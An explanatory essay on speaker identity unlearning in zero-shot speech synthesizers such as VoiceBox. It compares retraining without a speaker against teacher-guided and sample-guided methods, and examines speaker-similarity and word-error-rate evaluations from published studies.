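# What successful speaker erasure should look like in zero-shot speech synthesizers

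## How a zero-shot synthesizer copies a voice and how the copy is measured

A text-to-speech model turns written text into spoken audio. A zero-shot synthesizer is a text-to-speech model that also takes a short recording, called the prompt, and speaks the text in the voice on that recording. "Zero-shot" means that the model can imitate a new voice without extra training. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Microsoft's VALL-E, which works from three seconds of a stranger's speech. Meta's Voicebox, described in *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023), also works from three seconds of speech.

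Speaker erasure is the attempt to remove a synthesizer's ability to copy particular people's voices while leaving it intact for everyone else's. Most papers call it speaker identity unlearning and treat it as a branch of machine unlearning, which tries to remove chosen data or knowledge from a trained model. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as the first attempt on zero-shot synthesizers. Its method is for people who opt out of having their voices reproduced, and it cites the right to be forgotten in the European Union's data protection law. The test model was VoiceBox, which also makes it easiest to see where a copied voice comes from.

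### Filling in masked speech

VoiceBox learns a single task, restoring a blanked-out stretch of a recording from the remaining audio and the full transcript.

The recording first becomes a mel spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy in 80 frequency bands, with 100 frames a second. An alignment program then labels each frame with its speech sound, which makes the transcript exactly as long as the audio. A mask replaces a continuous stretch of the spectrogram, between 70 and 100 percent of its length, with zeros. In three out of ten training examples, the mask covers the whole spectrogram and leaves only the transcript.

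The training data have no labels for speaker, emotion or background noise. When some of the audio is left unmasked, it is the only evidence of how the masked part should sound, so the model can predict that part well only by inferring the voice from the unmasked audio.

A given gap has many plausible fillings, so VoiceBox learns a distribution over them, using a technique called flow matching. Take the true spectrogram $x$ and a grid of random Gaussian noise $x_0$ of the same size, and mix them in proportion $t$, a number between 0 and 1 (the published formula has one further, very small constant, left out here):

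$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x$$

The network receives this mixture together with the surviving audio $x_{ctx}$, the frame-by-frame transcript $z$ and the value of $t$. It has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the speech, which is $x - x_0$. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, counted only on the masked frames $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| m \odot \big[(x - x_0) - v(x_t, x_{ctx}, z, t)\big] \big\|^2$$

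To generate speech, the system draws fresh noise and moves it step by step along the directions the network predicts. By default this takes 32 evaluations of the network. The result is a spectrogram, which a separate program, the vocoder, converts into sound.

The system needs no extra components to copy a voice. It joins the prompt and the speech to be generated into one utterance, with the second part masked. A smaller model predicts how long each speech sound in the new text should last, and the main network then fills in the masked part as it would any other gap in a recording. Le and colleagues found that as they lengthened the prompt, the output's resemblance to it rose quickly and then levelled off.

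VoiceBox can use classifier-free guidance to adjust how closely its output follows the prompt. At each step it computes its prediction twice, once with the text and audio context and once with neither, and combines the results as $(1+\alpha)$ times the first minus $\alpha$ times the second. With eight or more network evaluations, a larger $\alpha$ gave a closer copy of the speaker.

VoiceBox copies speaking style, emotion and room acoustics along with the voice, and a user cannot request the voice of one recording with the emotion of another. VALL-E also preserves the emotion and acoustic environment of its prompt.

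### Text without a prompt

VoiceBox can also generate speech with the whole utterance masked, as often happened in training. Its only inputs are then the transcript and random noise. The transcript determines the words but has no information about a speaker's voice, so the voice depends on the noise, and a new noise sample can produce a different speaker for the same sentence. Kim and colleagues built their main erasure method on this property.

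How varied are these voices? Le and colleagues measured it with a Fréchet distance, which summarizes real and generated speech as two clouds of points in a feature space and computes how far apart the clouds lie. Lower is better, and a model has to produce both realistic and varied speech to score well. VoiceBox without a prompt scored about 156 or 160, depending on how it chose the durations. A synthesizer with a single voice scored 344. YourTTS, an older zero-shot model, scored 278 even though it received randomly chosen prompts from real speakers. A set of real LibriSpeech recordings scored 171, worse than VoiceBox, because it contains only some tens of speakers. (LibriSpeech is a public collection of English audiobook readings, and most of the experiments on erasure use it or one of its relatives.)

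However, the distance is measured to the training data, which for the English VoiceBox was 60,000 hours of audiobooks. A "random voice" from this model is therefore drawn from the kinds of voices that read audiobooks. The settings also affect how diverse the samples are. Weaker guidance made them more diverse, and too few network evaluations made them less so.

### A general skill

This procedure does not require the speaker to be in the model's training data. The same is true of VALL-E, which has a different design. It converts audio into sequences of discrete codes and uses a language model trained to continue them, so the opening of any recording can serve as a prompt for the rest. The training data included over 7,000 speakers, and Wang and colleagues tested the model only on other speakers. The model had learned to continue speech in the voice of the prompt, even when that voice was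 not in its training data.

Erasure from a zero-shot synthesizer is an odd problem because the model need not contain any record of the person to delete. The user supplies the voice with every prompt. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, describe training as building a representation space, a general map of voices on which the model can locate a new voice from a few seconds of audio. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, accordingly speculate that leaving a speaker's recordings out of the training data may not remove the voice.

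A model's general ability to copy voices may still be somewhat better for speakers in its training data. Lertpetchpun and colleagues expect a model to represent these speakers more strongly than others, because it learned to copy voices by training on them.

Both of these 2026 papers used other synthesizers. Lee and colleagues worked on F5-TTS, which also turns noise into speech in steps. Lertpetchpun and colleagues worked on StyleTTS2, in which a dedicated style encoder represents the prompt as a vector. The designs differ in where an engineer might intervene, but in each the voice enters through the prompt.

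### Scoring the resemblance

To say whether a copy succeeded, researchers borrow a tool from speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. A verification model converts a recording of any length into a vector of fixed length, the speaker embedding, and recordings of one person should land close together. Speaker similarity (SIM) is the cosine of the angle between the embedding of the prompt $p$ and that of the generated speech $g$:

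$$\mathrm{SIM}(p,g) = \frac{e(p)\cdot e(g)}{\|e(p)\|\,\|e(g)\|}$$

The maximum is 1, which means the vectors point in the same direction. Some papers compare the output with a version of the prompt that has passed through the synthesizer's vocoder. Le and colleagues recommend comparing it with the original recording instead, because vocoders differ between systems.

A SIM of 0.6, for example, can't be interpreted without knowing how real recordings score. Kim and colleagues measured this on random pairs of real LibriSpeech recordings using WavLM-TDCNN, the verification model they used throughout.

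| 100 pairs each | Mean SIM | Lower quartile | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Different speakers | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Their unmodified VoiceBox, which they trained on about 7,000 speakers, scored 0.649 on speakers absent from its training data. By this measure, a copy of such a speaker's voice is about as close to the prompt as a second real recording of that speaker would be.

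Kim and colleagues use the two quartile ranges as targets for a model after erasure. The ranges are useful as rough guides but work poorly as cut-offs, because a quarter of the genuine same-speaker pairs scored below 0.57 and a quarter of the different-speaker pairs scored above 0.17. Randomly paired speakers are also often easy to tell apart, for example because one is a man and the other a woman, so 0.09 is probably too low for two people who sound alike.

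SIM scores also depend on the recordings used. With the same verification model, Le and colleagues obtained 0.754 for real speech on a selection of LibriSpeech clips four to ten seconds long. Their VoiceBox scored 0.662 on those clips, which would be a typical same-speaker score in the table above but is well below the score for real speech in their own test. The difference was larger in tests by Lee and colleagues, where an unmodified F5-TTS scored 0.668 on LibriSpeech speakers and only 0.217 on a collection of emotional speech. That model had not undergone any erasure, so a low SIM alone does not prove that a speaker has been erased.

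The scale of the scores differs between verification models. Lertpetchpun and colleagues used wavlm-base-plus-sv, under which copies by the unmodified StyleTTS2 scored between 0.85 and 0.90. When they secretly replaced the prompt with a recording of somebody else, the output still scored 0.61 to 0.68 against the original speaker. A score of 0.66 is therefore typical for two recordings of the same person under WavLM-TDCNN, but can come from two different people under wavlm-base-plus-sv.

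### Checking that the output is still speech

SIM has a blind spot: a model can score low by producing no intelligible speech whatsoever. Papers therefore report word error rate (WER) next to it. A speech recognizer transcribes the generated audio, and a program compares the transcript with the text the model had to speak. With $N$ words in that text, and $S$ wrong words, $D$ missing words and $I$ extra words in the transcript,

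$$\mathrm{WER} = 100 \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

The recognizer itself makes mistakes, so even real LibriSpeech recordings have a word error rate of 2.2 percent in the tests by Le and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. VoiceBox scored 1.9 percent in the first set of tests and 2.1 percent in the second. Scores around 2 percent are as good as this measure gets, and small differences between them mean little.

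One baseline that Kim and colleagues tried shows why both SIM and WER are needed. It trains the model to make its output for an erased speaker's prompt as different as possible from the original model's. SIM for the erased speakers dropped to 0.179, almost within the range for real strangers, but WER rose to 47.2 percent. Kim and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to produce noise for those prompts.

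Le and colleagues point out, though, that a higher WER does not always mean worse speech, because expressive or noisy speech is harder to transcribe. This applies to a model that answers with varied voices. WER also depends on the recognizer, which differs from paper to paper.

Human listeners also judge the copies, usually by rating how alike two recordings sound from 1 to 5. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 25 listeners gave the unmodified VoiceBox about 4.5 for copies of both retained and erased speakers, while real recordings of the same speakers got 3.7 and 3.9. The copies may have scored higher because listeners were told to consider speaking style, acoustics and background noise as well as the speaker. A copy reproduces the room acoustics of its prompt, which a second real recording might not share. In a listening test by Le and colleagues, real speech scored higher than VoiceBox,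 4.01 against 3.71, so ratings like these are safest to compare within one experiment.

### The erasure task

With these measures in hand, the task can take a formal shape. Let $S$ be a set of speakers. The forget set $F$ contains the speakers to erase, and the retain set $R = S \setminus F$ contains all the others. Write $x^s$ for a prompt from speaker $s$, $y$ for the text, and $\hat{x}_y^{\,spk=s}$ for speech that delivers $y$ in the voice of $s$. The original model $\theta$ produces $\theta(x^s, y) \approx \hat{x}_y^{\,spk=s}$ for every speaker. Kim and colleagues ask two things of the model after erasure, $\theta^-$:

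$$\theta^-(x^r, y) \approx \hat{x}_y^{\,spk=r} \quad \text{for } r \in R$$

$$\theta^-(x^f, y) \approx \hat{x}_y^{\,spk\neq f} \quad \text{for } f \in F$$

The model must keep copying the retained speakers, but when the prompt comes from an erased speaker, it must speak the text in some other voice. SIM should therefore be high for $R$ and low for $F$, and WER should be low for both.

Kim and colleagues also require that the replacement voice not settle into a fixed style from which someone could trace the speaker, although their formula leaves this out. They give the example of a model that merely shifts the pitch of the voice. Its output would differ from the target, but a malicious user could shift the pitch back.

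Papers define $S$ differently. Lertpetchpun and colleagues define it as the speakers the model originally learned to generate, although they also test on unseen speakers. Lee and colleagues argue that most real erasure requests will come from people outside the training data. A zero-shot synthesizer should be able to copy anyone who has not asked for erasure, so the retain set $R$ is in practice the rest of humanity, and an experiment can check only a sample of it. The membership of $F$ also changes as requests arrive over time. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) study this setting in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*.

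The condition on $F$ rules out one voice and permits any other, so there are four candidates for what the model should do instead. It could behave like a retrained model, meaning one trained from scratch on the same data without the target speaker's recordings. It could answer the speaker's prompts in random voices, which is the goal of Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU), the main method in the 2025 paper. It could answer them in one fixed substitute voice. Or it could refuse to produce speech for them.

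## Matching a model retrained without the speaker

The retrained model has the longest history of the four candidates because it comes from general research on deleting data rather than speech research. Under the retrain criterion, erasure succeeds if the erased model is indistinguishable from one retrained by the same procedure without the speaker's data.

### From withdrawn medical records to a definition

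In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) studied how to delete a person's data from a trained model. One of them had received an email from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million volunteers, saying that some participants no longer wanted researchers to use their data. Researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers on those records, and a trained model doesn't store each person's data in a separate row that can be deleted.

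Let $A$ be a training algorithm, $D$ a dataset and $D_{-i}$ the same dataset without record $i$. A deletion operation $R$ takes the dataset, the trained model and the number of the record, and returns a new model. Ginart and colleagues count it as real deletion if, for every dataset and every record,

$$R\big(D, A(D), i\big) \overset{d}{=} A(D_{-i})$$

The sign $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. The starting weights and the order of the data differ from run to run, so retraining twice on identical data produces different models, and there is no single correct model to match.

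Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, gave essentially the same definition in terms of people. When a user revokes access to all their data, whether one record or many, the company must produce a model that could plausibly have come from training without it. For a synthesizer, that data is all the recordings of one speaker. The general idea is older than either paper. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point to work from over two decades ago on "decremental learning" in support vector machines, an early kind of classifier.

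Retraining from scratch always meets the definition, since it is the right-hand side of the formula. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) calls it the trivial deletion operation. But it takes a lot of computation, and much of the research looks for ways to reach the same result with less. Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into shards, train one model on each and combine the models' answers by majority vote. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it. On two simple datasets this was 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than full retraining. On the image collection ImageNet it was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points, though starting from a pretrained model reduced that loss. The method would be awkward for a synthesizer, because spectrograms have no obvious equivalent of a majority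 vote.

### What speaks for it

The criterion is exact in that it requires zero influence, but only from the records that somebody has asked to remove. Differential privacy, a well-known alternative, limits how much any one record can influence a model, but the limit is never zero. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that a limit of zero for every record would prevent the model from learning anything.

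The retrain criterion also spares developers from deciding whether the model should respond to an erased speaker's prompt with a random voice, a fixed voice or silence, because whatever the retrained model does is correct by definition.

Matching a retrained model also fits a request to delete data. Bourtoule and colleagues describe retraining as a step that certifies to data owners that their share of the data is gone. If a person objects to a company having used their recordings, the company ends up with the model it would have had without those recordings.

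But the definition covers only the influence of the deleted data. Ginart and colleagues stress that deletion and privacy are separate properties. They note that even an algorithm that publishes its whole dataset could support deletion, as long as it stopped publishing the deleted record.

### Why it works for a classifier

The criterion works best for a closed-set classifier, which must give each input one label from a fixed list. In *Speech Unlearning*, Cheng and Amiri (2025) studied a closed-set task, speaker identification, in which the model must name the speaker in a recording. They used VoxCeleb1, which has 148,000 utterances from 1,211 speakers. In one version of the task, the model has to forget everything about a speaker.

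If a developer retrains this classifier without one of the 1,211 speakers, the new model will have 1,210 labels and none for that person. It therefore cannot identify them and will attribute any recording of them to someone else.

Cheng and Amiri tested quicker methods, without a retrained model for comparison, and none came close to this result. They aimed for chance accuracy on the forgotten speakers, which is about 0.08 percent with 1,211 labels. The original models averaged 85.6 percent. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get the forget set wrong, lowered this to 14.5 percent but also cut accuracy on the retained data from 87.3 to 17.1 percent. The four other methods left accuracy on the forgotten speakers at 39 to 44 percent and still reduced accuracy on everyone else by more than a third.

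In a second version of the task, the model has to forget only some randomly chosen recordings. A model retrained without those would still have a label for each speaker and plenty of other recordings to learn from. It should recognize the deleted recordings about as well as others outside its training data, such as the test set, on which the original models scored 68.6 percent. Cheng and Amiri set chance accuracy as the ideal here too, which is far below what retraining would produce. So even in a classifier, removing data takes away an ability only if the ability depends on that data.

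### Retraining VoiceBox

A zero-shot synthesizer has no list of speakers, and it should keep its general ability to copy voices even when trained without one person's recordings. Kim and colleagues tested this by fully retraining a model.

They trained VoiceBox for 500,000 steps on LibriHeavy, a corpus of about 50,000 hours of English speech from about 7,000 speakers. They then picked ten speakers at random from the middle half of the corpus by amount of audio, those with between 440 and 4,603 seconds. The ten averaged about 20 minutes each, for a total of a little over three hours, or less than a hundredth of one percent of the corpus. They trained a second VoiceBox the same way but without the ten speakers. To make a third model, they fine-tuned the original for another 145,000 steps on only the retained data, which approximates retraining with less compute.

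To test the models, Kim and colleagues set aside about five minutes of speech from each of the ten speakers and used three-second prompts. For comparison, they used LibriSpeech speakers who were not in any model's training data.

| Model | SIM, ten removed speakers | WER, ten removed speakers | SIM, LibriSpeech speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 2.1 | 0.649 |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 2.2 | 0.643 |
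| Fine-tuned on the retained data | 0.675 | 2.3 | 0.658 |

For the removed speakers, all three models score within the same-speaker range of 0.57 to 0.76 and above its average of 0.66. Retraining moved the score about 3 percent of the way from the original model's score to 0.09, the typical score for different speakers. Kim and colleagues conclude that leaving a speaker out of the training data does not protect the voice.

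The drop from 0.708 to 0.687 may be no more than variation between training runs. Each figure comes from a single trained model, while the retrain criterion concerns distributions of models. The significance test that Kim and colleagues report covers all their methods at once, including several that changed the scores enormously, so it cannot settle whether this drop is real. Another reason for caution is that the fine-tuned model had trained on the ten speakers but copied them slightly less well than a model that had not.

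### From the result to the argument

The case against the criterion has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Erasing a voice from a synthesizer should stop the synthesizer from copying it.
2. A synthesizer retrained without the speaker's recordings still copies the voice.
3. So matching a retrained model is not sufficient for erasing a voice.

The second premise also has good support apart from the retraining test. Kim and colleagues tried their methods on a speaker who was absent from VoiceBox's training data, taken from LibriTTS, another corpus of read English. The original model copied this speaker with a SIM of 0.678. For such a person, $D_{-i}$ is just $D$, so the original model already meets the retrain criterion perfectly while producing a close copy of the voice. If Lee and colleagues are right that most requests will come from people outside the training data, this will be the usual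 case.

The premise could fail if a developer removed far more than ten speakers. A model trained on only a few voices would presumably be worse at imitating new ones, but it would be worse at imitating everybody, including the people in the retain set.

Besides being insufficient, a strict requirement that an erased model be indistinguishable from the retrained one would rule out any method that protects the voice. The erased model would have to copy the removed speakers about as well as the retrained model does, with a SIM near 0.687. The untouched model, with a SIM of 0.708, nearly meets this requirement. TGU fails it badly because it lowered SIM to 0.169, as its designers intended.

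The same gap appears in other kinds of generative model. Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that papers on unlearning often conflate: removal, which takes away the influence of particular training data, and suppression, which prevents particular kinds of output. They argue that neither achieves the other. One of their examples is CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data contained no copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model could still generate him, although he appeared only incidentally in people's personal photographs. A language model could likewise produce a phone number that its developers had deleted from the training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

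They also describe how a prompt can reintroduce what training left out. If a developer retrains a model without one person's records but with those of many similar people, a user who enters that person's address and demographic details may still get a correct guess about the person's health. The model has to infer the answer from hints in that example. A voice prompt is a much more extreme case because the recording already contains the voice that the speaker wants to protect.

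Removing more data isn't an obvious solution, because it's unclear where to stop. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer who wants a model without Spiderman has to decide whether to remove photographs of people in Halloween costumes, and whether to go on to comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue. A developer removing a voice would have to make similar decisions about relatives who sound like the speaker, then speakers with the same accent, and eventually anyone whose recordings help the model imitate people at all.

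### If the request is only about data

The first premise does not hold if the speaker never asked the company to stop copying their voice and only wanted to withdraw their recordings, because they had not agreed to the use of those recordings or no longer did. In that case, the retrain criterion is the right one, and the retrained model's high SIM is irrelevant.

This objection is fair, and the law does not clearly rule it out. Bogen and colleagues write that machine learning researchers often read the right to erasure in European data protection law as covering both training data and the models trained on it, but that its application to models is still debated. They add that a deletion request under that law might have nothing to do with a model's outputs.

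However, if a person wants their data removed, a model that merely declines to imitate them does not comply, because their recordings still shaped its weights. Suppression can even require the developer to keep using those recordings after the request arrives. In TGU, one training sample in five comes from the speakers to be erased. To protect the LibriTTS speaker, Kim and colleagues had to train the model on that person's voice for the first time. Bogen and colleagues find the same problem with output filters, which cannot block Spiderman without some information about what he looks like.

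A person may well want a developer both to remove their recordings from the training data and to stop the model from imitating their voice. These requests need different responses. The developer could retrain without the recordings and then suppress the voice, but suppression would need at least some audio of the speaker. Someone who wants the company to hold no recordings of them would have to choose between that and suppression.

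A person who asks only for deletion also can't check by listening that it happened. The original and the retrained VoiceBox both copied the removed speakers closely, so a listener would not be able to tell from one prompt which model had produced the speech. The obvious alternative is for an auditor to inspect the weights.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that comparing weights cannot show whether a record was deleted, because a developer can reach the same weights with or without it. Each training step computes the average weight change for a small batch of examples and applies it. Different batches can produce almost the same average. A developer with a full log of the training run can therefore find every step that used the record and search for a batch without it that gives nearly the same change.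 The edited log shows the same weights at every step without using the record. An auditor who recomputes each step, allowing for rounding errors, would accept this log, so the developer could claim to have deleted the record without changing the model.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and demonstrated it on standard models and datasets. Their paper covers supervised learning, where every example has a label, and not speech synthesis. They also concede that a forged log that passes one verification scheme might fail another. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure. Bourtoule and colleagues had already noted that training on different data need not produce different parameters, and offered their training algorithm as evidence instead. A speaker can therefore rely on a company's claim to have retrained only to the extent that someone has inspected how the company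 did it.

### A small advantage for speakers in the training data

The other serious objection is that retraining still does some good, even if both premises are true. If a model copies the people in its training data a little better than strangers, retraining it without a speaker would at least remove that advantage.

The VoiceBox results give this only weak support. The original model scored 0.708 on the ten speakers it had trained on and 0.649 on LibriSpeech speakers it had not, a difference of 0.059. After retraining without those ten speakers, the difference was still 0.044, so most of it must have come from something else, such as clearer recordings or voices that are easier to copy. Training explains at most about 0.015, and that estimate again rests on one model of each kind. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a VoiceBox trained on LibriTTS, the order was reversed,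 with speakers in the training data scoring 0.503 and those outside it 0.610. The first group's recordings also led to about twice as many word errors, so they were probably harder material.

The ten speakers came from the middle half of the corpus by duration, so the experiment did not cover narrators with many hours of audio, for whom an advantage would be most likely. The result is also only an average, which could hide a speaker with an unusual voice that the model cannot approximate from other people's recordings.

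Lertpetchpun and colleagues expected seen speakers, those in the training data, to be harder to suppress than unseen ones. They tested this on StyleTTS2 with either one or fifteen speakers to erase. Their methods fine-tune the model to produce a retained speaker's voice when prompted with an erased speaker's. The target voice comes from either the original model (the teacher) or the style encoder, and an optional extra loss pushes the output away from the erased speakers. They measured success with AUC, which is 1 when the similarity scores of retained and erased speakers separate perfectly and 0.5 when they do not separate at all.

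| AUC | One speaker, seen | One speaker, unseen | Fifteen speakers, seen | Fifteen speakers, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Teacher target | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Teacher target, extra loss | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Encoder target | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Encoder target, extra loss | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Lertpetchpun and colleagues compare the best result in each column, which gives 0.95 against 0.99 for one speaker and 0.77 against 0.81 for fifteen. They take this as consistent with their hypothesis. Unseen speakers did better with every method.

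The size of the effect is much less certain. The best results for fifteen speakers come from different methods, and the model that scored 0.81 had a word error rate of 18 percent on the erased speakers' prompts, compared with about 3 percent for the model that scored 0.77. Using the encoder target with no extra loss left the speech intelligible in both cases, and the difference there is only 0.01. In the one-speaker test, each column depends on a single person. The unseen speaker had an AUC of 0.59 before any erasure, so the model was already worse at copying that voice.

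A confound also affects every row. The seen speakers came from two training subsets of the LibriTTS-R corpus, and the unseen speakers came from two development subsets with only 73 people in total. The groups therefore differ in their recordings and in the number of retained speakers, as well as in whether the original model trained on them. Separating one person from the rest may have been easier in the unseen group, where there were at most 72 other voices to preserve. A cleaner test would train two synthesizers, one with a given set of speakers and one without them, and then try to suppress those speakers in both.

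Even if the effect is real, it concerns how hard a voice is to suppress and is weak evidence of how well an unmodified model copies it. Before any erasure, StyleTTS2's average similarity to its prompts was 0.88 for seen speakers in both the one-speaker and fifteen-speaker tests. For unseen speakers, it was 0.85 in the first test and 0.90 in the second. Retraining would turn a seen speaker into an unseen one, which might make the voice somewhat easier to suppress later, but without that suppression the model would still copy it about as well as before.

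## Producing random voices when prompted with the speaker

Kim and colleagues found that a retrained VoiceBox still copies the speakers left out of its training data. They then set a criterion for the model's output. When the prompt comes from an erased speaker, the output voice must differ from that speaker's and must not always have the same style. Their plain-language summary describes the goal as a "random, untraceable voice".

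The rule against a consistent style comes from their example of a synthesizer that shifts the pitch of the erased voice. It would still do the hard part of the imitation, and a user could reverse the shift to get new speech in that voice.

### Three meanings of "random"

A random voice in this sense has three properties, and a model can have some without the others. Let $P(V \mid f)$ be the distribution of output voices $V$ when the prompt comes from the erased speaker $f$.

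Unlikeness means that the voices drawn from $P(V \mid f)$ do not resemble $f$. Kim and colleagues measure this with SIM.

Independence means that the output voice carries no information about which erased speaker the user prompted:

$$P(V \mid f) = P(V \mid f') \quad \text{for all } f, f' \in F$$

If $F$ contains only one person, this equation holds trivially, even for a pitch shift. The comparison then has to be with the voices the model would produce if the developer had used the same method to erase somebody else.

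Diversity means that $P(V \mid f)$ is spread over many voices, so that the same prompt gives a different voice from call to call.

Five possible models show how these properties come apart.

| Answer to an erased speaker's prompt | Unlikeness | Independence | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's voice with a fixed pitch shift | Yes, if the shift is large | No | No |
| One fixed voice shared by all erased speakers | Yes, if the voice resembles none of them | Yes | No |
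| A different fixed voice for each erased speaker | Yes | No | No |
| A fresh random voice on every call | Almost always | Yes | Yes |
| A random voice that sometimes copies the target | Not always | No | Yes |

The model that sometimes copies its target is the easiest to miss, because most papers report SIM as an average. Suppose it copies the target in one call out of ten and answers like a stranger in the other nine. With the averages that Kim and colleagues found for real recordings, 0.66 for the same speaker and 0.09 for different speakers, its mean SIM would be

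$$0.1 \times 0.66 + 0.9 \times 0.09 \approx 0.15$$

That is within the range for real strangers, but a user who tries ten times can expect one good copy. The model's output also isn't independent of the prompt's speaker, since it produces speaker A's voice more often when prompted with A than with B.

### What an untraceable voice requires

A user can undo a pitch shift because the shifted output still depends on the target's voice, so the output voice should be independent of the target's. If the output voices have the same distribution for every erased speaker, the output carries no information about which of them was in the prompt, and no processing of the output alone can recover that speaker's voice. The user could still give the output and a real recording of the target to a voice conversion program, which changes the voice in a recording to another. But this would work equally well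 with the user's own speech, so the erased model would have contributed nothing to the imitation.

This reasoning does not require the output voices to vary. Kim and colleagues object to a style that could reveal the speaker's identity, but one fixed voice shared by all erased speakers would be completely consistent without identifying any of them. They also argue that consistent patterns on the forget set help an attacker reverse-engineer it, which is true only if the patterns differ between erased speakers.

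The problem would be less obvious if the developer randomly assigned each speaker a different fixed voice. Nobody could turn these voices back into the originals, so the pitch-shift attack would fail. However, each voice would work as a pseudonym, so anyone who knew the assignments could hear a clip and name the person whose recording was the prompt.

Researchers have tested similar options for speaker anonymization, which disguises the voice in an existing recording. *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers* (Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues, 2019) compared one target voice for everybody, one permanent target voice per person, and a new random target for every utterance. An attacker then used speaker verification to work out which disguised recordings came from a given person. The researchers scored the attacks by equal error rate, which is the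 error rate when false matches and missed matches are equally common. Guessing gives 50 percent, and the attacker's rate on undisguised speech was 4.31 percent.

When a neural method always converted each speaker to their own target voice, an attacker who knew the method but not the assignments had an error rate of 43 percent, close to guessing. The rate fell to 0.20 percent for an attacker who also knew the assignments, far lower than on undisguised speech, because each speaker now had a distinctive target voice that identified them. A synthesizer cannot keep such assignments secret, because anyone with a few seconds of a speaker's voice can prompt the model and hear the substitute voice.

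Choosing a new random target for every utterance gave little protection either. The attacker who knew only the method had an error rate of 5.42 percent, barely worse than on undisguised speech. Srivastava and colleagues conclude from their tests with fully informed attackers that the converted speech still contained speaker information. The random-target recordings were therefore diverse but not independent of the original speaker. These error rates do not apply directly to erasure, because voice conversion starts from a recording of the person saying the same words, while a synthesizer starts from text. But an erased synthesizer also receives a recording of the person, and some of that voice could leak into the output in the same way.

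Later work on anonymization favors target voices that are independent of the speaker but not diverse. *Evaluating X-vector-based Speaker Anonymization under White-box Assessment* (2021) notes that voices remain distinguishable when each speaker is permanently assigned their own target voice, and instead evaluates a single target for all speakers. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) recommends the single target, partly because the choice of target voice then cannot be used to link a recording to its speaker.

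Varying the replacement voice may still have some value. If all erased speakers shared one replacement voice, a third party who recognized it would know that a clip came from an erased speaker's prompt, though not which speaker's. A new random voice each time would not reveal this. This risk is separate from someone recovering the erased voice or identifying the speaker.

### Sample-Guided Unlearning

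To train a model to produce random voices, a developer would ideally have recordings of many people saying exactly what an erased speaker said, with each speech sound lasting as long as it did in the original. VoiceBox needs the timing to match because it learns from audio and transcripts that are aligned frame by frame. No such recordings exist, so Kim and colleagues devised two workarounds.

Sample-Guided Unlearning (SGU) builds a training example from two real recordings:

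1. Take an utterance from an erased speaker and a randomly chosen utterance from a retained speaker, each with its own transcript.
2. Join the two recordings end to end, and join their transcripts in the same way.
3. Mask the whole of the retained speaker's part.
4. Train the model to restore that part from the erased speaker's audio and the joined transcript.

The model learns to continue an erased speaker's speech in a retained speaker's voice. The retained speaker changes from example to example, so the model doesn't learn a single replacement voice. Four out of five training examples are ordinary ones from retained speakers, which should preserve the model's normal ability to copy the voice in a prompt.

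VoiceBox normally learns to fill gaps that have audio on both sides. The weakness of this approach is that the mask has to cover the retained speaker's entire utterance, which leaves audio on only one side. Masking the middle of the joined recording would be worse, because the model would learn to switch between two people's tempo and rhythm partway through.

### Teacher-Guided Unlearning

Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU) avoids joined recordings by having the original model produce the missing data. As VoiceBox speaks in a voice determined by random noise when it has no prompt, it can read any transcript in a random voice with the right timing. The target for the erased model $\theta^-$ is therefore the behavior of the original model $\theta$ when it receives only text:

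$$\theta^-(x^f, y) \approx \theta(y)$$

The erased model should draw from the same range of voices as the other model. Because both sides of the formula are random, the two models need not produce the same voice on a given call.

Training starts with two copies of the original model. One stays unchanged and acts as the teacher, and the other is the student that will become the erased model. For a recording $x^f$ of an erased speaker:

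1. The teacher receives the transcript and fresh noise, but no audio, and generates a complete utterance $\bar{x}$ in a random voice.
2. The student receives the transcript and the unmasked part of $x^f$, as it would in ordinary training.
3. The loss compares the student's prediction for the masked part with the teacher's utterance $\bar{x}$ instead of the real recording.

In the notation used earlier for VoiceBox's training, with $\bar{x}_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\bar{x}$, the loss for erased speakers is

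$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| m \odot \big[(\bar{x} - x_0) - v(\bar{x}_t, x^f_{ctx}, z, t)\big] \big\|^2$$

For retained speakers the student keeps the original VoiceBox loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, with the real recording as the target. The total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

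The loss for erased speakers thus has four times the weight of the other, although only a fifth of the samples come from them.

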